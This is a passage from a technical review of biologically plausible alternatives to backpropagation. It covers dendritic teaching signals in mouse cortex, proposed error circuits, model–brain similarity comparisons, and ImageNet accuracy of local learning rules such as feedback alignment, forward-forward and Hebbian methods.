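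A single neuron may follow more than one learning rule. In April 2025 Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama reported in *Science* that they had imaged synapses in mice learning a new movement and found different rules on different branches of the same neuron. On the apical dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if neighbouring synapses were active at the same time. On the basal dendrites, they tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired. Blocking the neuron's spikes reduced strengthening only on the basal dendrites. Technology Networks' *Neurons Use Multiple Plasticity Rules for Learning Behavior* describes the result as a challenge to the prevailing view that a neuron follows one set of rules throughout.

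The basal rule is Hebbian. The apical rule is also local, but it depends on neighbouring inputs and not on the receiving neuron's spikes, so it has no counterpart in a model such as Oja's, which treats the neuron as a single point. An earlier experiment also suggested that apical and basal dendrites learn differently. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, trained mice to fear a sound and found that responses to it grew in the tuft, the outermost part of the apical tree, but not in the basal dendrites.

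### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite roles

Some chemical signals, such as dopamine, reach large groups of neurons at once. To test whether the brain also sends teaching signals to individual neurons, experimenters need to know which neurons should become more active and which less. Nobody knows this for ordinary tasks. A recording can show that a neuron's activity changed while an animal learned, but not whether the change helped.

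Francioni and colleagues solved this problem with a brain-computer interface, which let them decide how neural activity would lead to success. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, as MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported, and a January 2025 preprint gives the details. In each of six mice, they chose eight or ten large pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex and randomly divided them into two equal groups. A computer subtracted the second group's average activity from the first group's and used the difference to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the first group turned the pattern towards the target angle, and activity in the second turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water.

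On the first day, the experimenters set the target so that a mouse would succeed in about half of the trials by chance. Average accuracy was 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The first group of neurons stayed about as active, while the second became less active. The two groups were intermingled and equally active at the start, so the mice could not have solved the task by raising or lowering activity across the whole area.

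Francioni and colleagues used a microscope to record calcium signals, which indicate neural activity, close to each neuron's cell body and far out along its apical dendrite. Nearly every event appeared in both places, but its size in one relative to the other varied. For each neuron, they fitted a line that predicted the size of the dendritic event from the size of the event near the cell body, then measured how far each dendritic event was above or below the line. If the line predicts 10 and the measured size is 12, the difference is +2, which suggests that the dendrite received extra input of its own. Anaesthesia, which is thought to reduce feedback from other regions, lowered this measure. Activating a type of inhibitory neuron that sits in the top layer of the cortex and acts on the apical dendrites also lowered it.

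If the dendrites received only a broadcast signal, both groups should have shown the same changes as the pattern moved towards or away from the target. Instead, they showed opposite ones. The table gives the average dendritic signal in standard deviations:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Error shrinking | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error growing | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Error shrinking, dendrites inhibited | 0.06 | 0.02 |
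| Error growing, dendrites inhibited | −0.02 | 0.00 |

All six mice showed the opposite pattern. It also held among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of period, so differences in firing alone do not explain it. But the effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and appeared only in averages over hundreds of neurons. The combined dendritic signals from the last two seconds of a trial predicted success or failure with 57% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

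To test whether learning needs these signals, Francioni and colleagues trained other mice while using light to activate the inhibitory neurons. The difference between the groups disappeared (last two rows), and the mice hardly learned. Their accuracy was 51% early in training and 56% late, neither reliably above chance.

This is weaker evidence than the opposite signals themselves, because the light also reduced the rate of events near the cell bodies by nearly four fifths. The experimenters recalibrated the display with the light on, so the target was still within reach, but neurons that are much less active may learn less for other reasons. The test shows that learning fails when the apical dendrites are strongly inhibited, but it doesn't establish that the loss of the teaching signal is the cause.

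Even so, the experiment is the best evidence so far for neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. It favours one of the four classes that Bredenberg and colleagues distinguished, the one in which each neuron receives its own error. A purely Hebbian rule would not explain why the dendrites responded in opposite ways to the same movement of the pattern.

The case for backpropagation itself is much weaker. Francioni and colleagues did not measure changes in synapses, and they acknowledge that the dendritic signals may partly serve ongoing computation instead of learning. They do not know whether the signals come from higher cortical areas, chemicals such as dopamine or local circuits. They also do not know whether errors pass from one layer to the next, the defining step of backpropagation. The signals also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas backpropagation uses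 the error itself. Francioni and colleagues say difference target propagation could also explain the results, because the dendrites seemed to carry a target for the cell body.

Neurons outside both groups had no direct effect on the display, but those whose activity was correlated with one of the groups showed that group's dendritic pattern. This makes the signals harder to interpret. Some of these neurons may have influenced the display through the chosen neurons. If they did not, the signal depends on which neurons a cell tends to be active with, which is only a rough guide to the cell's own contribution.

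### Where the error could be

Theorists have proposed several circuits that could deliver a specific error signal to each neuron. They disagree about whether separate neurons, dendrites or changes in activity over time represent the error.

In the error-neuron model of Max and colleagues, pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex represent errors, while deeper ones, in layer 5, represent the input and pass it on. Max and colleagues placed the error neurons in the upper layers because experimenters have recorded responses to mismatches there in visual, motor and auditory areas. Errors and representations travel between areas along separate connections. Within each area, the error neurons send a local signal to the deeper neurons.

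Each deeper neuron has one compartment for ordinary input, one for errors and a cell body that combines them. Once the voltages have settled, and leaving out the leak of current from the cell,

cell body voltage = (a × input voltage + b × error voltage) / (a + b),

where a and b measure how strongly each compartment affects the cell body. If a is 9, b is 1, the input voltage is 10 and the error voltage is 20, the cell body settles at 11. The error has raised it from 10, and a synapse can use a voltage difference of this kind, multiplied by the sending neuron's firing rate, to change its weight. As b becomes small compared with a, the network behaves more and more like an artificial one trained by backpropagation.

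The model does not require each error neuron to be matched with a particular representation neuron, which removes one of the obstacles to standard predictive coding. It also allows connections between non-neighbouring areas, with densities taken from macaque visual cortex. However, it requires the cell body to simply add its two inputs, which is a weakness because experiments show that feedback to layer 5 neurons can amplify their activity in a strongly nonlinear way. Max and colleagues suggest that both kinds of input might instead arrive at the apical tuft and be added there. They consider this version compatible with the results of Francioni and colleagues.

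Dendritic target propagation, the method of Galloni and colleagues, needs no error neurons. Each excitatory neuron's apical dendrite receives excitation from the layer above and inhibition from neurons in its own layer, and the error is whatever remains when the two are added:

1. While the network responds to an image, the inhibitory connections learn to cancel the excitation from above, so the dendrite stays near zero.
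2. A teaching input pushes the output neurons towards their targets.
3. The excitation from above changes, but the inhibition does not yet match it. The dendrite now holds an error, which also shifts the neuron's own firing and so passes the error down to the next layer.
4. Each forward weight changes by rate × dendritic error × the slope of the neuron's response × the sending neuron's activity.

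In the original two-weight chain, w2 is 2, the output is 1 and the target is 2. If the feedback connection also has a strength of 2, the hidden neuron's dendrite at first receives 2 × 1 = 2 from the output neuron and −2 from the inhibitory neuron. When the output moves to 2, the excitation rises to 4 and the inhibition stays at −2, leaving an error of +2. With an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.2, the same amount as under backpropagation.

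Unlike most models, this network follows biology in keeping excitatory and inhibitory neurons separate and never letting a synapse change sign. Galloni and colleagues found that learning failed if the connections onto the dendrite-targeting inhibitory neurons stayed fixed at random values. The inhibition then cancelled the feedback poorly, and the weight changes pointed in directions far from the gradient. The model therefore predicts that these connections must change during learning, which experimenters could test.

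Galloni and colleagues also trained a similar network with a Hebbian rule and no feedback between layers. The hidden neurons became highly selective, but some responded to more than one kind of digit, and the network classified images poorly. They concluded that some signal from higher layers is essential for learning a task in several layers.

Max and colleagues object to models that construct errors in dendrites because these models require inhibitory neurons to copy the activity of pyramidal cells exactly. In their simulations, two earlier models of this type failed with more than two cortical areas. They did not test dendritic target propagation, in which the inhibitory connections learn, so it is unclear whether the objection applies to it.

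Randall O'Reilly, who is among Jang's co-authors, has long argued for a third possibility, in which no cell or dendrite has to represent the error explicitly. In a network with connections in both directions, activity first reflects a prediction and then the actual outcome. The change in any neuron's activity between the two moments approximates its error. O'Reilly attributes the sequence to loops between the cortex and the thalamus that repeat about every 200 milliseconds. A synapse would follow the rule of contrastive Hebbian learning:

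change in weight = (product of the two activities in the second phase) − (product in the first phase).

Jang and colleagues tested this rule in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the fibres leading to a CA1 neuron for 200 milliseconds and injected current into the neuron at the same time. In each half of that period, both activities were either low or high. The table takes low as 1 and high as 2 to show what each rule predicts. The last column gives the measured strength of the synapses half an hour later, where 1 means no change, with its standard error:

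| First half, second half | Temporal-derivative rule | Plain Hebbian rule | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high | +3 | +5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| High, low | −3 | +5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Low, low | 0 | +2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| High, high | 0 | +8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

A plain Hebbian rule predicts the greatest strengthening for steady high activity, but that pattern had no significant effect. The rule also cannot explain why the first two rows differ, since they contain the same amount of activity in a different order. Those two rows clearly differ, but it is unclear whether rising activity differs from steady low activity, because the difference of 0.30 is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

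The slices came from the hippocampus of young mice, but the theory is mainly about the neocortex. Jang and colleagues also imposed the activity themselves, so the experiment shows that synapses can respond to a change in activity, not that such changes carry errors in a living brain. They always changed the activities of the sending and receiving neurons together, and the effect of changing only one is unknown. They suggest that the mechanism may be two competing enzymes, a fast one that strengthens the synapse and a slow one that weakens it.

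The dendritic signals in the mouse experiment tracked the rate of change of the error on the screen, averaged over two seconds. O'Reilly's rule depends instead on how the neurons' own activity changes within a fifth of a second, so the experiment does not support the theory.

### How feedback connections could get the right weights

The circuits of Max and colleagues and of Galloni and colleagues both send signals back through separate connections, which need suitable weights. The brain-computer interface shows that the brain must find these weights at least partly by learning. Each chosen neuron affected the display through a number in the experimenters' computer, positive for one group and negative for the other. No connection in the brain could have started out as a copy of that number, so the mouse's brain must have learned its sign from experience.

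Galloni and colleagues started with feedback weights equal to the forward weights, then showed that the method still works if the two sets start out different and learn separately. Mihai Petrovici's group in Bern, which also contributed to the error-neuron model, has proposed a more specific mechanism, called spike-based alignment learning, for neurons that are connected in both directions and fire partly at random. If the forward connection is stronger, a random spike in the first neuron will trigger a spike in the second more often than the reverse. Spike timing shows which connection is stronger, and the synapses can change until the imbalance disappears. Like the weight mirror, the method uses noise to recover the forward weight. In simulated cortical circuits, the feedback weights aligned with the forward ones and carried useful error signals.

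Tomaso Poggio and colleagues at MIT have proposed a network that organises its own feedback. One stream of neurons runs up through the layers and another runs down, and a repeated pattern of four changeable synapses links them. The connections start out random and develop through heterosynaptic plasticity, in which activity at one input to a neuron changes the synapses at others. In simulations, the circuit learned about as well as backpropagation. Anatomists could look for the four-synapse pattern in real cortex.

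Both proposals weaken the weight transport objection, because in each, local changes produce suitable feedback weights. But their support so far comes from simulations, and the mouse experiment fits less exact kinds of feedback as well as it fits either proposal.

### Comparing trained models with brain recordings

Researchers can study the brain's learning rule indirectly, by training models with different rules and comparing which model's activity is most like the brain's. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity in this way. Each rule was used to train a separate copy of the same small image-recognition network on 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and a fifth copy kept its random starting weights.

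The brain data were scans of three people looking at 720 pictures of objects. For every pair of pictures, Leutenegger calculated how different the network's responses were and how different the responses in a given brain area were. The similarity score is the correlation between these two sets of differences. In the primary visual cortex, known as V1, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Similarity to V1 |
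|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 57.4% | 0.027 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 |

On these figures, training of any kind makes a network less like V1. All the scores are very low, but the scans are noisy, and by a rough estimate even a good model should reach only 0.051. Predicting from a single number for each picture's brightness scored 0.054, slightly more than the untrained network. In an area that responds to objects, three of the four trained networks scored higher than the untrained one, but the learning rules did not differ reliably from each other.

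The V1 result did not hold up. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), Leutenegger traced it to how the original analysis processed the data. The brain responses contained a pattern common to all the pictures, and with that pattern left in, the comparison mainly reflected how strongly each picture activated V1 overall, which depends largely on its contrast. Removing the pattern reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Of 28 versions of the analysis, the untrained network was clearly ahead in five, the network trained with backpropagation in nine, and neither in 14.

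Leutenegger also used the networks' features to predict the response at each point in V1 directly. The network trained with backpropagation predicted these responses better than the untrained network and the networks trained with the other three rules. Its advantage over the untrained network also appeared in all eight people in a second set of scans. This is still poor evidence that V1 learns by backpropagation, because in the first dataset the best network's predictions had a typical correlation of only 0.088 with the measured responses, while predictions from a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast reached 0.111.

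In the corrected analysis for *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), similarity to V1 fell by 0.040 with predictive coding and by 0.031 with backpropagation. The paper originally reported that the local rules predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity preserved this similarity better than backpropagation did. Leutenegger withdrew that claim in August 2026 after finding a software error that affected only those two conditions.

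The correction also shows how hard it is to test a learning rule through a single implementation. The predictive-coding network's first layer changed by only about 2% during training, and its third layer did not change at all. Backpropagation trained the last layers of both this network and the spike-timing network. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what either rule would produce if it trained the whole network effectively.

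Differences in accuracy are another problem, since a network may resemble the brain less simply because it has learned less. Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) avoided this in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* by comparing models at equal accuracy. They trained recurrent networks with either e-prop or backpropagation through time, and compared the networks' activity with several well-known sets of neural recordings. One of their methods, Procrustes analysis, rotates and rescales one set of activity patterns to fit another as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch.

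At equal accuracy, the two rules matched the recordings about equally well. *Multiple temporal credit assignment rules achieve comparable neural data similarity* reported the same result for rules that approximate the gradient, and found that a network's architecture and starting conditions affected the match more than the learning rule did. So a biologically plausible rule can match recordings well, but a good match cannot show which rule the brain uses.

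E-prop's success does not support rules confined to single neurons, because e-prop relies on neuron-specific feedback, as *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026) notes. Francioni and colleagues looked for this kind of signal in dendrites.

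## Accuracy and scale, 2018 to 2026

A learning rule that fits the anatomy can explain the brain only if it can also learn what people learn. Researchers have tested this mostly with image classification, and the hardest common test is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training photographs. Rules that send a fairly accurate error back to each hidden neuron have come within one percentage point of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, while rules that send back no error are still far behind.

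### Feedback alignment and target propagation on ImageNet

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, compared feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation with backpropagation on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They argued that a model of learning in the brain must be realistic in its behaviour as well as its physiology, because people learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution.

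Bartunov and colleagues gave each image position its own weights instead of using convolutional networks, the standard design for images. A convolutional layer uses the same set of weights at every position, so it detects the same pattern anywhere in an image. Doing this in a brain would require many separate neurons to keep identical weights, and no evidence suggests that they do.

They also removed a remaining use of backpropagation from difference target propagation. The original version used gradients to set the target for the last hidden layer, probably because the correct answer contains so little information. With ten classes, the learned inverse would have only ten possible output targets from which to compute useful targets for perhaps 1,000 hidden neurons. One of the new versions gave the inverse more information by adding output neurons that carried random features of the hidden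 layer.

Many of the methods classified digits well but were much less accurate than backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) reports collected ImageNet accuracies of 6.9% for feedback alignment and 1.7% for difference target propagation, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Al Mubasher and Awad put feedback alignment at about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy, so backpropagation reached only about 28% in these networks.

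Poor tuning probably does not explain the failure of target propagation, because Bartunov and colleagues chose network designs that suited it and searched for the best settings for each method separately. They concluded that the brain must either use a better algorithm than those they tested or rely on adaptive abilities that their networks lacked.

### Better feedback closes most of the gap

*Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) repeated the ImageNet test with ordinary convolutional networks and added sign-symmetry, in which the feedback weights copy only the signs of the forward weights. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with connections that skip layers, sign-symmetry reached 62.1% accuracy, against 66.9% for backpropagation and 9.5% for feedback alignment.

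Sign-symmetry did just as well without the skip connections, which might have helped by giving errors a shorter path. In AlexNet, an older and shallower network, it reached 52.4% and backpropagation 50.9%. The gap was somewhat larger when Xiao and colleagues trained a network to locate objects in photographs, although they used settings optimised for backpropagation.

Sign-symmetry works surprisingly well, given that it can get even the sign of an error wrong. Suppose a hidden neuron feeds two neurons through weights of 3 and −1, and their errors are 1 and 2. Backpropagation gives the hidden neuron an error of 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, but sign-symmetry gives it 1 − 2 = −1. Evidently a network can learn despite many such mistakes if the feedback is right often enough.

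Accuracy improves further when the feedback matches the forward weights more closely. Al Mubasher and Awad report ImageNet error rates for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, of 23.4% with the weight mirror, 23.9% with the Kolen-Pollack method and 22.9% with backpropagation. Product feedback alignment, introduced in *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, reached up to 69.30% accuracy in ResNet-18, compared with 69.69% for backpropagation.

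These results show that a network can learn without exact copies of its forward weights and lose almost no accuracy, although the methods still send errors back from the output.

Direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to each part of the network, loses more accuracy. In October 2026 Lin and colleagues reported that it reached 44.2% on ImageNet in a 32-layer network, where backpropagation reached 69.2%. In a small vision transformer it reached only 0.7%, compared with 73.6% for backpropagation. Their own version, which uses small helper networks to adapt the feedback to each input, reached 61.3% in the 32-layer network and 66.3% in the transformer.

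Those figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because Lin and colleagues divided each network into only three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their version reached 55.4% with four modules and 50.5% with 16, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation.

### Forward-forward networks reach ImageNet

In July 2025, *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* reported that forward-forward networks were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than networks trained with backpropagation, and that there were no known successful extensions to harder datasets. One obstacle was that the best versions assigned part of every layer to each class, so a task with 1,000 classes would need extremely wide layers.

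Two months later, Gong and colleagues removed this requirement. They divide each layer's activity into patches, calculate the goodness of each patch, and use fixed random weights to convert these values into a score for each class. Each layer then learns from the error in its own scores, without negative examples, so the method is closer to training with local classifiers than to Hinton's original algorithm.

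An 11-layer network trained in this way reached 26.21% accuracy on ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad compare this with 76.21% for a standard ResNet-50 trained by backpropagation. More than half of that 50-point gap probably reflects differences in the networks and how they were trained, because the gap was 23.2 points when Gong and colleagues used the same eight-layer network for both methods (23.0% with local learning and 46.2% with backpropagation).

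Gong and colleagues got their best result, 51.6%, from a ResNet-18 with four times the usual number of channels. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions, and four times as many channels means about 16 times as many weights in most layers. They did not train this wider network with backpropagation, but an ordinary ResNet-18 trained that way reaches nearly 70%.

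*Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reports that another forward-forward variant reached 25.7% accuracy when trained from scratch on ImageNet and 66.0% with transfer learning. Transfer learning starts from features a network has already learned elsewhere, so the higher figure is weak evidence of what the forward-forward algorithm can learn by itself.

More recent work has narrowed the gap with backpropagation on smaller datasets. In *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026) trained a 16-layer network that reached 73.0% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 87.6% for backpropagation. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and smaller images, the figures were 50.3% and 54.2%. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 49.9%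 on Tiny-ImageNet and 89.4% on CIFAR-10, the latter level with the best result it lists for difference target propagation.

### Hebbian, settling and dendritic networks

The most successful deep Hebbian method is SoftHebb, in which neurons compete for each input but the losing neurons also learn slightly. It reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, according to Gong and colleagues, 27.3% on ImageNet.

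Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón let only the winning neurons learn and combined this with the BCM rule and inhibition between neighbours. Their network, with three convolutional layers, reached 75.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as when they trained it entirely by backpropagation. That baseline is weak, because both versions trained for only 20 passes through the data and deeper networks trained by backpropagation exceed 90%. The Hebbian version also used backpropagation to train its final classifier.

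Some Hebbian work is still at an early stage. The network in *Supervised Hebbian learning in Deep Counterstream Associative Networks* (Knoblauch, 2026) sends one wave of activity forward from the input and another back from the correct output, and Hebbian rules link the two where they meet. Knoblauch tested it only on handwritten digits reduced to black and white. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity has reached 95% accuracy on digits, but Al Mubasher and Awad found no competitive results for it beyond small and medium-sized image tests.

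Equilibrium propagation has reached 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 0.6 percentage points behind backpropagation through time. Later work trained it on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Predictive coding matches backpropagation in small convolutional networks and comes close in networks of about 15 layers on Tiny-ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad found no result for either method on full ImageNet or in a language model.

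They also describe dendritic localized learning, a 2025 method based on the separate compartments of a pyramidal neuron. Several kinds of network trained with it, including transformers, have reached accuracies competitive with backpropagation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and small subsets of ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad count such dendritic rules as strictly local, which makes this method the most promising in that group, but nobody had shown that it works on the full ImageNet dataset.

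The table collects the main results. Where no network is named for backpropagation, both methods trained the same one.

| Method and year | Test | What returns from the output or later layers | Accuracy (%) | Backpropagation (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference target propagation, 2018 | ImageNet, no shared weights | Target activities | 1.7 | about 28 | about 26 |
| Feedback alignment, 2018 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Error through fixed random weights | 9.5 | 66.9 | 57.4 |
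| Sign-symmetry, 2018 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Error through weights with the right signs | 62.1 | 66.9 | 4.8 |
| Weight mirror, 2019 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Error through learned weights | 76.6 | 77.1 | 0.5 |
| Kolen-Pollack method, 2019 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Error through learned weights | 76.1 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Product feedback alignment, 2024 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Error through a product of feedback weights | 69.3 | 69.7 | 0.4 |
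| Direct feedback alignment, 2026 | ImageNet, ResNet-32, three modules | Output error through fixed random weights | 44.2 | 69.2 | 25.0 |
| The same with helper networks, 2026 | ImageNet, ResNet-32, three modules | Output error, adjusted to the input | 61.3 | 69.2 | 7.9 |
| Equilibrium propagation, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | A small change in activity | 88.3 | about 88.9 | about 0.6 |
| Predictive coding, 2025 | Tiny-ImageNet, about 15 layers | Errors between neighbouring layers | – | – | small |
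| Dendritic localized learning, 2025 | CIFAR and ImageNet subsets | No error, by the survey's classification | – | – | small |
| SoftHebb, 2023 | ImageNet | Nothing | 27.3 | 76.2 (ResNet-50) | 48.9 |
| Hebbian with BCM rule, 2025 | CIFAR-10, three layers | Nothing | 75.2 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Forward-forward, 2025 | ImageNet, 11 layers | Nothing | 26.2 | 76.2 (ResNet-50) | 50.0 |
| Forward-forward, 2025 | ImageNet, eight layers | Nothing | 23.0 | 46.2 | 23.1 |
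| Forward-forward, 2026 | ImageNet-100, 16 layers | Nothing | 73.0 | 87.6 | 14.6 |

### Why accuracy falls as networks get deeper

A layer trained on its own objective may discard information that is useful only in combination with what later layers compute. The original forward-forward algorithm shows this effect. When Gong and colleagues used it to train an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from one layer to the next. With their own method, accuracy rose with depth in the same network.

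Jiang and colleagues tested the importance of errors from later layers more directly. They divided their 16-layer network into groups and allowed backpropagation within each group but not between groups:

| Layers per group | ImageNet-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no errors between layers) | 73.0 | 50.3 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 84.0 | 54.5 |
| All (ordinary backpropagation) | 87.6 | 54.2 |

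On ImageNet-100, each increase in the distance that errors could travel improved accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, groups of two brought no benefit, but groups of four were enough to match backpropagation. How far errors need to travel therefore depends on the task as well as on depth.

A poorly chosen local objective also lowers accuracy. Jiang and colleagues found that earlier forward-forward methods trailed backpropagation by about 5 points on CIFAR-100 and 28 on ImageNet-100. They attribute much of the gap to the usual measure of goodness, which sums squared activities separately for each channel and so ignores which channels are active together.

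Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions, and every activity is either 0 or 1. For one class, both channels are active at the first two positions. For another, the first channel is active at the first two positions and the second channel at the other two. Each channel's goodness, the sum of its squared activities, is 2 for both classes, so these values cannot distinguish the classes. If the layer adds the two channels at each position before squaring, the total is 4 + 4 = 8 for the first class and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for the second.

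Jiang and colleagues let each layer learn which channels to combine in this way and measured goodness over both large and small patches. Together these changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 64.9% to 71.6%, with no errors sent between layers. Better local goals can evidently close part of the gap, but not yet all of it.

Hebbian layers also receive no signal about which features matter for the task, and competition can make their codes so sparse that later layers get little useful information. Before the work of Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón, the best network in which only the winning neurons learned had a single convolutional layer and reached 72.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a three-layer version reached 64.6%.

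Methods that do send errors back lose accuracy with depth for a different reason. Small inaccuracies in the feedback accumulate across layers. Suppose the feedback at each layer has a correlation of 0.9 with the correct error, and the mistakes at different layers are independent. The correlation falls to about 0.35 after 10 layers and about 0.12 after 20. This helps explain why feedback alignment can work in a shallow network but fail in ResNet-18, while the weight mirror, whose feedback is much more accurate, still works with 50 layers.

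The main drawback of networks that settle is their computing time, which grows with depth. Al Mubasher and Awad report that, on small photographs, the version of predictive coding that matches backpropagation's gradients needed about 100 times as much computation as backpropagation.

### Memory, speed and energy

Backpropagation has to store every layer's activity until the error signal returns to that layer. A layer trained on its own objective can discard its activity once it has updated its weights and passed its output on. For one network on CIFAR-100, Gong and colleagues calculated that backpropagation had to store 150 megabytes of activity, compared with 1.25 megabytes for their method.

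The reduction in total memory is smaller. Training Jiang and colleagues' network on ImageNet-100 took 16.75 gigabytes with backpropagation and 10.18 with their layer-by-layer method, a reduction of 39%. Most of the reduction came from not storing activity, and the rest from having fewer weights. Training in groups of four layers, which combines local learning with backpropagation, took only 8.74 gigabytes because the network calculated goodness in fewer places. It was also more accurate than purely local learning.

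Local methods also allow layers to update at the same time, which should make training faster. Jiang and colleagues estimate a speed-up of up to 5.2 times if each layer has its own processor. On a single graphics processor, however, their method handled 550 images per second, compared with 559 for backpropagation. Lin and colleagues estimate that their method makes the backward calculation 4.4 times faster in ResNet-32, but they counted only the slowest layer's time, which assumes that all layers run in parallel.

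Faster updates help little if a method needs many more of them, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that layer-by-layer training generally takes longer to converge. In *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025), forward-forward matched backpropagation's accuracy on small networks that classified digits and clothing, but it took 4 to 13 times as long and used 3 to 10 times as much energy. Experiments on ordinary hardware have therefore clearly confirmed only one of these advantages, lower memory use.

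### Whether today's chips favour backpropagation

Defenders of local learning can reply that testing it on ordinary hardware is unfair. Al Mubasher and Awad draw on Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds partly because it suits the available machines. Graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what backpropagation requires. Local rules often involve sparse activity and updates at irregular times, which these chips handle inefficiently.

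Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of nervous systems, suit local rules better. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and their neurons communicate by spikes. Some, such as Intel's Loihi, can change their own weights using local rules. On one large sparse-coding problem, Loihi was up to 100,000 times faster than a conventional processor and used up to a million times less energy.

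That problem did not involve training a deep network. Al Mubasher and Awad note that engineers usually train large spiking networks on graphics processors, using backpropagation with a smooth approximation of the spike, and then move them to neuromorphic chips. One spiking transformer trained with such an approximation reached 85.65% on ImageNet, but nobody has found a local rule that trains spiking networks to this level.

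Hardware also cannot explain all of backpropagation's advantage. Knoblauch compares backpropagation with estimating each gradient separately by raising and lowering one weight at a time, which takes two forward passes per weight. A network with 25 million weights would need 50 million passes for a single step, whatever chip it ran on.

Forward-forward networks fall short on ImageNet even after full training runs, so slow hardware does not directly explain the low accuracy of local rules. Slow hardware alone would make a local rule take longer to train, but would not lower its final accuracy. It may still contribute indirectly, since researchers can run fewer experiments and tune less when each run is slow.

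Local learning may already be worthwhile where energy matters more than accuracy. In the binary version of forward-forward, each neuron randomly outputs 0 or 1, with a probability that depends on its input. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning* estimates that this version would use 10 to 100 times less energy with almost no further loss of accuracy. According to the paper, a saving this large could justify accuracy 10 to 20 points below backpropagation's on CIFAR-10, but the ordinary version's small saving could not.

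### A test for closing the gap

In their August 2026 survey, Al Mubasher and Awad say they would be proved wrong about the limits of local learning if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or in a language model comparable to GPT, with a similar amount of computation. They exclude even methods that use random feedback, so the weight mirror and product feedback alignment do not count, despite both methods' results on ImageNet.

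They found no published method that passes the test. There is especially little evidence on language models, because most of the methods in the table have been tested only on images. E-prop, which was designed for sequences, has learned speech recognition and two Atari games, but no network trained with it has matched an ordinary transformer at modelling language. The October 2026 results of Lin and colleagues don't pass either, because their method uses the output error and is still more than 7 points behind backpropagation on ImageNet.

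The test is reasonable for anyone who hopes to replace backpropagation with strictly local learning. It is less relevant to the biological claim, because learning in the brain may not be strictly local in this sense. Francioni and colleagues recorded dendritic signals in mice that differed between neurons according to each neuron's effect on the task. A rule that used such signals could fail the test and still describe how the cortex learns.

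## Giving each neuron a readable goal, 2017 to 2026

Strictly local rules are still less accurate than backpropagation on large tasks, but that might be acceptable if they made networks easier to understand. The most developed attempt to show that they can do this gives every neuron a goal that a person can read, such as passing on the information an image shares with its correct label. Makkeh and colleagues call these networks infomorphic, because the information they process shapes them.

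### Splitting information into parts

In the 1990s Jim Kay and William Phillips proposed a goal for neurons called coherent infomax. Each neuron receives input to process and input that supplies context, and its goal is to pass on only the information on which the two agree. Information theory measures information in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit.

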